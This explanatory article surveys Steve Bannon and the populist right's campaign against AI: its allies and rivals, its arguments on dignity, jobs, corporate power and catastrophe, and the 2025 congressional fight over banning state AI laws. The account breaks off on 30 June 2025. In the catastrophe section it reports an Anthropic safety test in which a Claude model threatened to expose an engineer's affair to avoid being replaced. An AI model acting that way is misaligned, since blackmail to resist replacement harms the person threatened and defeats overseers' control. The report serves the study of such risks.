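# Steve Bannon and the populist right's opposition to AI

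## Steve Bannon, his allies and their opponents on the right

Steve Bannon is an American political strategist and broadcaster. He ran Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, served as White House chief strategist until Trump fired him in August 2017, and has hosted *War Room*, a daily political show, since 2019. He is one of the loudest opponents of advanced AI in Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. This puts him in conflict with people on his own side, because Trump's second administration wants AI built quickly and regulated lightly.

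The conflict is mainly between two parts of Trump's coalition. The populist right sets ordinary workers and families against corporate and political elites, and it counts technology companies among those elites. The tech right consists of the technology investors, founders and officials who support Trump and want light regulation of AI.

### Bannon and War Room

Bannon has a Harvard MBA and made money on Wall Street and in Hollywood, but he describes himself as a defender of the working class (NPR, *Steve Bannon praises Trump's strategy, wants DOGE's receipts*, 2025). He wants higher taxes on the wealthy, tariffs to bring back well-paid factory work, and less immigration, both legal and illegal. The business wing of the Republican Party disliked most of these positions before AI became an issue.

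Bannon holds no post in the second Trump administration, but he hosts *War Room*. Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, put the show's output at 22 hours a week, with four hours every weekday and two on Saturday. The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* described the show as built to get its fans to pressure Republican politicians. Bannon names a politician, says what that politician should do, and tells listeners whom to call.

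Transcripts from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that monitors the show to criticise it, give a fair idea of how this sounds. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon to Jim Jordan* (2023) records Bannon reading out the House switchboard number in October 2023, while Jordan was trying to become Speaker, and adding that calls to local offices also work well. Six months later, when Bannon wanted Speaker Mike Johnson removed, he again told listeners to call local offices, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon tells listeners to call their representatives* (2024). Guests make similar appeals. In Media Matters' *Bannon guest Cleta Mitchell* (2026), Mitchell asks listeners to call the White House and demand that Trump veto a housing bill until Congress passes an elections bill she wants. War Room's website has a "Get Active!" menu with an app called BillBlaster.

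It is hard to know how many people call. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) credited Bannon in August 2024 with a million followers on the video site Rumble, but that figure doesn't show how many of them call. The show's hosts and viewers are better evidence of its reach. Members of Congress filled in as hosts that summer, while Bannon served four months in prison for defying a congressional subpoena. Pager and Haberman (2025) reported in *Bannon, Musk tiff will 'affect everybody'* that Trump and a number of his allies watch the show closely.

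### How AI became a War Room subject

AI became a topic on the show through transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond present human limits, including by merging them with machines. Bannon was already discussing transhumanism in February 2021, when he claimed in a broadcast that transhumanists care nothing for anyone's religion and want only eternal life. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* (2021) quoted the broadcast with open scorn. He was then thinking mostly of biotechnology, and the theme fit with his attacks on COVID-19 vaccines.

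*War Room* also gave transhumanism its own editor, Joe Allen. He studied cognitive science and human evolution as they bear on religion, took a master's degree at Boston University, and toured the world as an arena rigger for rock bands and cage fights, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book, *Dark Aeon*. In an interview that Blaze Media reported, Allen defined transhumanism as the drive "to use science and technology to go beyond the human". This definition is broad enough to cover gene editing, brain implants and chatbots, so when language models became good, *War Room* already had a way to interpret them and an editor to discuss them.

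By the end of 2025 Bannon ranked AI above every other issue. In December he was prominent in the right's quarrel over Israel at AmFest, the conference of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. Speaking to Jon Stokes for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* a few days later, he dismissed that quarrel as "noise" and called AI "the central issue of our time". His concerns range from the loss of entry-level jobs to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.

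### The allies

Few of the other important figures answer to Bannon. Mike Davis, a lawyer for Trump, heads the Article III Project, a conservative legal group. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reported that Davis lobbied by phone alongside Bannon during the fight over the proposal and, by his own account, raised the matter with Trump.

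Three are politicians. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, works on AI bills with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, objected that the moratorium violated states' rights. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has proposed a single federal rulebook for AI with protections for children and artists. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it (*Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, 2026).

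The other two are organisers. Amy Kremer is a conservative activist whom Bannon introduced on War Room's *Episode 5289* (2026), in April 2026, as coming from Humans First, "Joe Allen's new group". The group campaigns to make the most dangerous frontier models subject to government approval. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that argues for a cautious approach to the technology.

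### The tech right

Bannon's opponents were late to support Trump. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has said he voted for Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, after the assassination attempt at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and donated more than $277 million to Republicans in that election, according to Stein (2025) of *The Washington Post*. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is also a former Democrat. He gave millions to Trump's campaign after the Biden administration moved to regulate large technology companies. David Sacks, another investor, was the White House's "AI czar" when Mitchell wrote about the dispute in January 2026. His senior adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm.

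Bannon told Mitchell that this makes the White House technology office "basically captive" to the industry. The careers show access but not who is persuading whom, since an investor who already believed in light regulation would not need to be persuaded.

Part of the tech right is accelerationist, meaning it wants AI developed as fast as possible. But the tech right's main practical demand is narrower. It wants to stop states from setting their own AI rules. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* quotes a post by Andreessen that says "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." The argument is that a large company can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules and a new one can't. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), most White House officials believe that America will beat China in the AI race by keeping regulation light and knocking down most state AI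 laws.

Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two new super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections. The committees were to target politicians sceptical of AI.

These men are not a bloc, though populists tend to call them all "oligarchs". Stokes, who builds AI writing tools for a living, points out that several of them are in bitter public feuds with one another, that Andreessen regards himself as an opponent of Big Tech, and that Musk has repeatedly warned about superintelligence.

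### The quarrel over visas

That word was first used seriously in a fight about immigration. The H-1B visa lets foreigners with technical skills work in the United States for up to six years, and technology companies depend on it. In December 2024, before Trump took office, Bannon and other activists attacked the programme as a way to undercut American workers with cheap foreign labour. Musk, who has said he once held the visa, replied that America has far too few engineers who are both very talented and very motivated. He also called Republican opponents of the programme "hateful, unrepentant racists", after a run of anti-Indian posts online.

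After Trump sided with Musk, Bannon escalated. In January 2025 he told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he would have Musk "run out of here by Inauguration Day", and Axios' *Bannon vows to have Musk "run out" of the White House* (2025) reported the promise. Some of his remarks were abuse about Musk's South African birth, but he also made a more lasting political argument, that Musk's ideas amount to "techno-feudalism". He explained the term to Inskeep a few days later by saying that the Silicon Valley oligarchs do not believe in self-government. He called the difference between them "a fundamental chasm".

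In the same interview, Bannon listed three things he liked about Musk, including Musk's backing for Trump in 2024 and his plan to cut the federal bureaucracy. He said the billionaires were about to sit behind Trump at the inauguration because Trump had broken them and was showing them off. When Inskeep asked whether the tech leaders might instead be getting what they wanted while Bannon's side got nothing, Bannon replied that it was all a process.

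Bannon lost on the immediate question. Musk was still there after Inauguration Day, and in March he was powerful enough that cabinet members were challenging his authority over their departments. Trump had sided with the tech right in public, but policy later moved some way towards the populists. The administration raised the H-1B fee to $100,000, though Woolf reports that this was still not enough for leading MAGA voices. The clash was not about AI as such, but Bannon later made nearly the same charge about AI, that a few rich men were taking decisions that belong to citizens.

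### Preemption and executive orders

Most of the later disputes are over whether the federal government or the states may regulate AI. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can use preemption to replace fifty sets of rules with one, or to remove state rules and put little in their place. The populists suspect the tech right of wanting the second. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objects on a different ground, that preemption "takes away our sovereignty".

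An executive order is much weaker than a federal law, because it is a president's instruction to federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law. In his order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to recommend a federal law that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's policy. The state laws stand until judges agree with the task force or Congress passes such a law.

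### Four coalitions

DeSantis and Hawley objected to the December order. A month later Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. The tech accelerationists want faster development, and some of her sources see Andreessen as the group's leader. The populists, including Bannon, want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing. A pro-family coalition worries about chatbots' harm to children, including cases of suicide and fake pornography. A national security coalition fears that China will profit from American technology, and it clashed with the administration over selling Nvidia's chips there.

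Bannon considers the accelerationists by far the strongest of the four "on paper". Discussing her article on *War Room*, Mitchell told him that the other three were united against the accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the three make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. He is an advocate, and no poll accompanies the number.

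"United" also overstates how much the three coalitions agree. They all think the technology companies should not get everything they ask for, but otherwise they want quite different things. Allen wants the states to impede the companies as much as possible, and he calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, speaking for the pro-family side, asks for a government working group on technology and the family and a council where religious Americans can talk to Kratsios. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wants the companies held accountable but is just as worried that too much regulation would let China win the AI race. One bill seems unlikely to satisfy all three men, although Estes thinks Blackburn's could come close.

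Bannon now has allies well outside the right. In September 2026, he and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, were both due to speak at a gathering in Washington to press for guardrails on AI, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026). Their policy proposals remained far apart, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026).

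Some Trump supporters fit neither camp. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, fought the moratorium because it threatened a child-protection law she had just helped to pass, but she still wants Texas to be a "light touch" state that attracts AI companies. In a single letter, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI and refused to give up their power to regulate it. Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist, called transhumanism a threat "from the pathetic boardrooms of hell" and, in the same speech, urged the country to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI. These are officials and advocates, so their positions don't show how Trump's voters divide, but they do show that a Republican can side with Bannon on one AI question and Andreessen on another without feeling that they have changed sides.

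## What the populist right says is wrong with AI

Republicans can divide like this because the populist case against AI consists of several arguments, and someone can accept one without the others. Populists argue that AI degrades human dignity, destroys jobs, gives a few companies power over everyone else, and could end in catastrophe. They usually make these points together, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

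Joe Allen's *Dark Aeon*, a 500-page book that War Room Books published in August 2023, makes the populist right's longest case against AI. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Dark Aeon*, Allen compares the wish to escape human limits with Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement. He argues that the COVID-19 pandemic advanced transhumanism, and he ends with the threat of runaway AI. Josh Hawley made the case more briefly on 4 September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), an annual gathering in Washington. Bannon gave the closing remarks there and has made similar arguments in interviews.

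Speakers on technology at earlier National Conservatism Conferences had mostly discussed censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). In 2025 they criticized AI itself. During the conference, Trump dined down the street with technology executives and sat next to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

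### Human dignity

Hawley gives the clearest version of the dignity argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. The American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the "common man".
2. Transhumanists want to overcome the limits that ordinary people share, such as frail bodies, limited minds and death.
3. People who despise those limits end up despising those who live within them, above all those who live by physical labour.
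4. AI advances the transhumanist project.

He concludes that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist."

Hawley relies on Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, for the third premise. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley takes the "few" to be an elite that means to rule. That reading is strained, since Huxley also wrote in that essay that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Huxley's eugenics gives Hawley better support, but a text from 1957 is weak evidence of what AI founders think now.

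The premise also has a gap, because people can want to cure a weakness without having contempt for those who suffer from it. And if equal worth depended on equal ability, people would already be unequal in worth, since their abilities differ. Hawley himself bases equality on the belief that all people are creatures of one God, so no class of them may rule the rest. By that standard, an enhanced human would still be a creature of God and would have no more right to rule than anyone else.

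Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise, the step from what some founders believe to what AI products do. Some founders do hold transhumanist beliefs, and Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, is a product of them. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces an "up wing" politics, built on the hope of overcoming natural limits, back to early transhumanist thought and describes its growing connections to power. But most AI products aren't implants, and a program that drafts contracts doesn't extend its user's life.

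Hawley seems to see the difficulty, because he says AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". That makes the founders' beliefs irrelevant and shifts the argument to AI's effects. The effects he lists are mostly lost jobs and more powerful technology companies, and those claims need their own evidence. He also predicts a caste system in which genetically modified people rule the rest, but that would require gene editing, not just AI. The pro-technology newsletter Faster, Please! objected that Hawley had turned the AI revolution into "mostly a transhumanist plot".

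Allen avoids the problem by defining transhumanism broadly. The publisher's description of *Dark Aeon* on Goodreads quotes him calling transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", which at this stage "consists of billions using smartphones". This definition doesn't require the founders to be wicked, and Allen writes of "good people constructing a digital abomination". But it would also cover listeners who use the app that *War Room* offers them.

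Bannon made a better argument to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, in 2025. He expects AI, robotics, gene editing and chip design to combine to produce an "enhanced" human being. Parents who think enhancement is wrong would then have to decide whether to enhance their children anyway, because their children would have to compete with enhanced ones. He guesses that at least a third of people would accept enhancement, and that 10% would quickly become 30% as others worried about falling behind. The numbers are invented, and the argument applies much more to implants and designer babies than to chatbots. But it depends only on competition between families and doesn't require anyone to have contempt for the common man.

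Some of the objections are also religious, treating the building of a godlike machine as idolatry or worse. Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA*, a commentary hostile to both camps, quotes Bannon's claim that "the Antichrist is actually being built today in these research labs". He has also called Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic horsemen of the apocalypse. Allen told Salon that Bannon does not mean the horsemen literally but is much more literal when he calls transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. At NatCon, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a holy war against AI developers, describing them as "apostates to our faith".

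The claim that a machine is an idol can't be tested by experiment, but many religious people reject it. Truthdig cites a survey in which 77% of pastors agreed that God can work through AI, although only 12% were comfortable using it to write sermons. It doesn't name the survey, so it is hard to tell how representative those pastors are. The investor Peter Thiel, who calls himself a Christian and funds anti-ageing research, also expects an Antichrist. He thinks it would be a world government, which frightened people might set up to control AI. At NatCon, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared technology founders with the Founding Fathers, but he seems to have persuaded few in the room.

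### Work

The second argument is that AI will take entry-level and working-class jobs faster than people can adapt. Bannon and Hawley disagree about who will lose their jobs first. Bannon told The Harvard Salient that the jobs at risk are administrative and technical ones that people hold in their twenties, not blue-collar ones. Hawley starts with America's 3.5 million truckers, who he expects will lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles "near instantly", then turns to factories, fast food and banks.

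Hawley argues that the harm goes beyond lost wages. He says a man without work cannot support a family or be independent, and so is not free. He therefore wants to reserve most jobs for people. Only humans would drive trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatments, and companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine.

Both men rely on a forecast by Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published the forecast along with Bannon's prediction that entry-level jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated". Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reported that Bannon then warned of "mass unemployment" on *War Room*. Hawley cited the same forecast at NatCon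 as proof that the threat was not a conspiracy theory.

Amodei has since wavered. Lichtenberg (2026) traces the changes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. By June he was again warning of lasting job losses.

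The best evidence for Bannon comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations fell 16% relative to those in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The August 2026 revision, with data through June, put the gap for young workers at 19%. It arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they fired more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does people's tasks for them, and the gap remained when the economists excluded technology firms or accounted for interest rates and remote work.

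They also found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy, and they don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, shows a similar pattern. It puts the number of white-collar jobs in the United States at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–19 trend would predict. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its recent average. The 1.5 million gap is not a count of jobs lost to AI, and Irwin and Brown cite higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

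On the other side, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked directly at unemployment in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* and found no spike. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Because unemployment in this group always rises in summer, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Graduates also hadn't fared significantly worse relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

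These findings are compatible. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead would widen the gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measure, but Fairlie and Wu would count that person as employed. A household survey may also miss a modest rise in unemployment in such a narrow group.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, although hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. Overall unemployment was 4.2% in June. McCrory works for a company that sells AI, but his finding also contradicted its chief executive.

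Marc Andreessen is blunter. Fairlie and Wu quote him as saying that AI was a scapegoat, because until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, something other than AI explains much of the early decline. But his remark also implies that AI became good enough after that, so it gives little reason to worry less about job losses in 2027.

So far, the evidence supports Bannon's narrow claim that young people are finding it harder to enter certain office jobs, and AI is a plausible cause. It doesn't support claims of "mass unemployment" or Hawley's claim of a sudden collapse in trucking. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it could still come true.

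Wynton Hall, a conservative author, warns that fear of job losses serves to promote redistribution. He has a point, since the forecast has come with proposals for redistribution. Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue in the same interview, and by June 2026 he was calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. But a forecast can help supporters of redistribution and still be correct. And Hawley doesn't want cash payments to replace work. His position is close to that of Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, who according to Irwin and Brown wants to put full employment ahead of cash for displaced workers.

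### Power

Bannon calls the third danger "techno-feudalism", and commentators call the men he means "broligarchs". The claim is that a few companies already control what citizens see and say, and that AI will give them control of the economy too. Hawley describes two decades of innovation as a one-way "power transfer" in which companies recorded people's behaviour and sold their attention without real consent. AI companies then trained their models on copyrighted work, by his count enough to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. He wants to give people property rights in their data, let them sue, and repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

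Bannon told The Harvard Salient that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter have no competitors because the Justice Department let them become monopolies. He said they now also want the public to underwrite their AI spending. He put this "bailout" at $500 billion in one answer and $500 million in another.

Oddly, Amodei gives the strongest reason to worry. He told Axios that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". A government or company has to bargain with people when it needs their labour, but it wouldn't have to if AI did the work. This could happen without a conspiracy or even a monopoly, but only if AI replaced most labour, which the employment data don't yet show.

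The charge of monopoly is weaker for AI than for search or social media, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Musk's xAI compete with one another. Bannon's career also counts against Hawley's claim that technology companies "decide who can speak and who not". In the same Harvard interview, Bannon said his show was the country's number two podcast even though Spotify, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had all banned it.

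A more serious reply is that government oversight also concentrates power. Hawley wants the government to inspect every frontier AI system, and Thiel fears that officials would use the danger of AI to justify much greater control. Populists who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley haven't really explained why the inspectors would stay independent of the companies they inspect.

### Catastrophe

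Bannon made his broadest argument in his closing remarks at NatCon. He granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides", but called it "a bottomless pit" with a downside "that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". He didn't want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, to take that risk on behalf of everyone else. On *War Room* he has gone further and said the work "must be stopped".

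He borrows much of this from the people he attacks, citing AI executives when he says that the greatest transformation in human history is close. Salon traces the underlying idea to a 1993 paper by the mathematician Vernor Vinge. Vinge expected that people would be able to build a machine more intelligent than themselves by 2030, and that machines would then improve themselves and progress would escape human control.

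AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems under human control, worry about the same process. They reason that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that the makers might be unable to correct it. They can also cite experiments. In one Anthropic test, which Axios described, a Claude model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it, and threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Bannon's case would be stronger if he explained the downside as these researchers do.

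The populist right's reasons differ from those of AI safety researchers in a way that matters for policy. Bannon puts much of the blame on the builders themselves, who he says don't believe in the Judeo-Christian West and are after eternal life, money and power. For safety researchers, a laboratory that lost control of a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if its builders were devout, patriotic Americans. Many safety researchers would also welcome a reliably safe superintelligence, whereas Allen objects to trying to build one at all. When someone posted Hawley's speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI safety write, one commenter welcomed him as a potential ally but thought he might be less attuned to the risk of extinction.

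Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings are effectively marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. Allen similarly told The Blaze that the promise of "god-like" AI is probably a "sales pitch", although he expects the technology to have real power. If they are right, Bannon is repeating the marketing of the companies he opposes. However, Acemoglu now thinks human-level AI might arrive in less than the 60 years he once expected.

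Another problem with Bannon's argument, as he states it, is that it could be made against almost any new technology. If nobody can describe the downside, nobody can weigh it against the upsides he concedes. Ignorance of the downside is a good reason to test powerful systems before releasing them, but a much weaker reason to stop building them permanently.

### The China objection

The main objection to all four arguments comes from the White House, which says China will take the lead if the United States holds back. Michael Toscano, one of the pro-family advocates, replied at NatCon that winning the AI race doesn't justify every sacrifice, and described the official message as a willingness to give up even "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". This is a reasonable reply on jobs and family life, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks losing the race would put the country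 under Chinese domination.

In 2025 Bannon mostly treated the objection about China as an excuse. He told The Harvard Salient that the "oligarchs" were using the Chinese threat to avoid antitrust action and get public money. They may well have been, but the threat could still be real.

By September 2026 Bannon had a more direct answer, which he gave at the Pro-Human Assembly, the Washington gathering with Bernie Sanders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, organised the event. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. China would get "no chips, no black marketed chips" and no chance to steal American technology. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he thought Congress would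 take too long to slow AI down, and that he said "this is going to have to be executive action". Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Bannon's answer partly meets the objection. Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of chips, so an effective cut-off would slow China down and let the United States regulate without losing its lead. His answer also exposes an inconsistency in the administration's position, which opposes regulation for fear of China but allows Nvidia to sell chips there. But the cut-off would have to work, and Bannon acknowledges, by mentioning black-market chips, that smugglers get around the existing controls. China can also make its own chips.

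Even a successful cut-off would only delay China. A delay might be enough for safety tests that take a few months, or for rules to protect children and workers, but not for someone who thinks superintelligence "must be stopped", because a Chinese superintelligence that arrived a few years late would be just as catastrophic. To prevent that, the United States would need China to stop too, which is the aim of Sanders's treaty. Bannon's quarantine would probably make such a treaty harder to get, unless Washington were willing to offer China the chips in exchange.

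## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, came up with the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025. He first suggested it in 2024, according to AEI, another right-leaning think tank. He told a House committee that it would give innovators "some breathing space" while a national market for AI developed.

His model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access for three years. Congress made that ban permanent in 2016. An article in The Washington Times (2024) used the same precedent to argue for overriding California's AI rules.

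The 1998 act is a weaker precedent than it seems, because barring states from taxing internet access reduces their revenue without removing anyone's legal protections. A ban on state AI laws could stop states from enforcing rules that protect people, with nothing to replace those rules until Congress acts. The act's history also gives states reason to doubt that a "temporary" ban would end on time.

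### The House and Senate texts

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) proposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. In May, the committee added a ten-year version to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. Under section 43201, quoted in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, no state, city or county could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

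Because the text blocked enforcement, it applied to existing laws as well as new ones. It exempted "generally applicable" laws, as Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* points out. A state could still prosecute someone who used AI to commit fraud, but it couldn't enforce a law written specifically for AI.

The House passed the package in May. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, admitted she hadn't known the 940-page package contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote against the package if it came back from the Senate with the ban still in it. The Verge put the Republican margin in the House at eight votes, so party leaders had to take her seriously.

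Republicans had only 53 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to measures that affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws alone would not qualify, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition for states to receive federal money.

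The final drafts offered states a share of $500 million in new funding for BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme that pays for broadband. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that these drafts put a state's broadband money at risk only if it accepted a share of the $500 million. A state that turned down the new money could keep its AI laws.

Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued that small conservative states with large rural populations needed broadband funds, whereas California and New York could "afford to take a pass". If so, the Senate's version of the ban would have worked best in the states its supporters worried about least. Bannon made the same complaint much more crudely when he accused Cruz of forcing red states to choose between protection from AI and rural internet.

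### One rule or fifty

Supporters of the moratorium mostly shared Andreessen's complaint about a patchwork of state rules. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures pending across the country. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that the patchwork would "crush startups". Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was a surprising ally. He had signed his state's AI Act but wanted Congress to suspend state AI laws for several years while it wrote a national law.

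Thierer's number counts proposals, many of which never become law. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that state rules were targeted and easy to administer, and that the complaint about a patchwork was "not grounded in fact". That last claim goes too far, since even modest rules take effort to track when they differ, and Colorado's governor found the problem serious enough to want his state's law suspended.

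A national rule can also leave states free to act. The federal minimum wage sets a floor, and states may go above it. Congress could do the same for AI, although companies would still face different rules in different states. The moratorium offered neither a floor nor any other national rule. It would have removed state rules and left Congress to write a replacement later, with no deadline except the end of the ban.

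Conservative opponents appealed to states' rights. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against section 43201, according to a commentary on Fox News, though The Verge counted 37. The commentary also criticized California and Colorado for regulating too heavily, but called on Congress to block only that kind of law. State securities regulators warned in a letter that a moratorium would expose people to AI-powered scams. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, collected that letter with other objections.

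Mike Davis had the most effective slogan. He called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", Cheddar reported. "Amnesty" is an overstatement, because ordinary laws against fraud or discrimination would still have applied. But the ban would have frozen state laws passed specifically to deal with AI, including Angela Paxton's child-protection law in Texas.

Davis also told *War Room* viewers on 23 June that the ban would let technology companies censor conservatives, according to RedState (2025). He was thinking of laws in Florida and Texas that make it harder for platforms to suppress posts. The worry had some basis, because platforms use automated systems to rank and remove posts, and the House text covered "automated decision systems". But judges might equally have treated the Florida and Texas laws as generally applicable and let them stand.

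### The compromise

By late June the ban was already at risk. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats seemed ready to vote to remove it, so only a handful of Republican votes would be needed. Josh Hawley had promised on Bannon's show that week to get it removed, and Rand Paul of Kentucky also opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn had been the most outspoken Republican critic, and Cruz spent the weekend of 28 and 29 June negotiating with her. They agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt certain state laws, including some on children's online safety. Trump reportedly approved. With Blackburn's support, Republicans could lose Hawley's and Paul's votes and still keep the ban.

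Davis told Bannon that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", even though it shortened the ban from ten years to five and exempted more laws. Critics objected to a condition in the new text that protected the exempted laws only if they didn't place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. A company could have used that condition to challenge a child-safety law in court, and the strictest laws would have been the easiest to challenge. The compromise was also more dangerous to opponents because it had enough votes to pass.

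### 30 June 2025

Tina Nguyen of The Verge reconstructed the events of Monday 30 June, largely from interviews with Davis, Bannon and Republican lobbyists. Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. that day and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon hesitated, because he had other parts of the package to fight over and thought Blackburn had settled the matter. Davis persuaded him, and the two men and their guests spent hours urging viewers to contact their senators.

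When Davis went off air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. By his account, he told her his audience would back her and she didn't have to compromise. At about 2 p.m., a lobbyist texted Nguyen that Blackburn seemed to be preparing an amendment to remove the ban. Bannon announced on air at about 6 p.m. that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters she hadn't.

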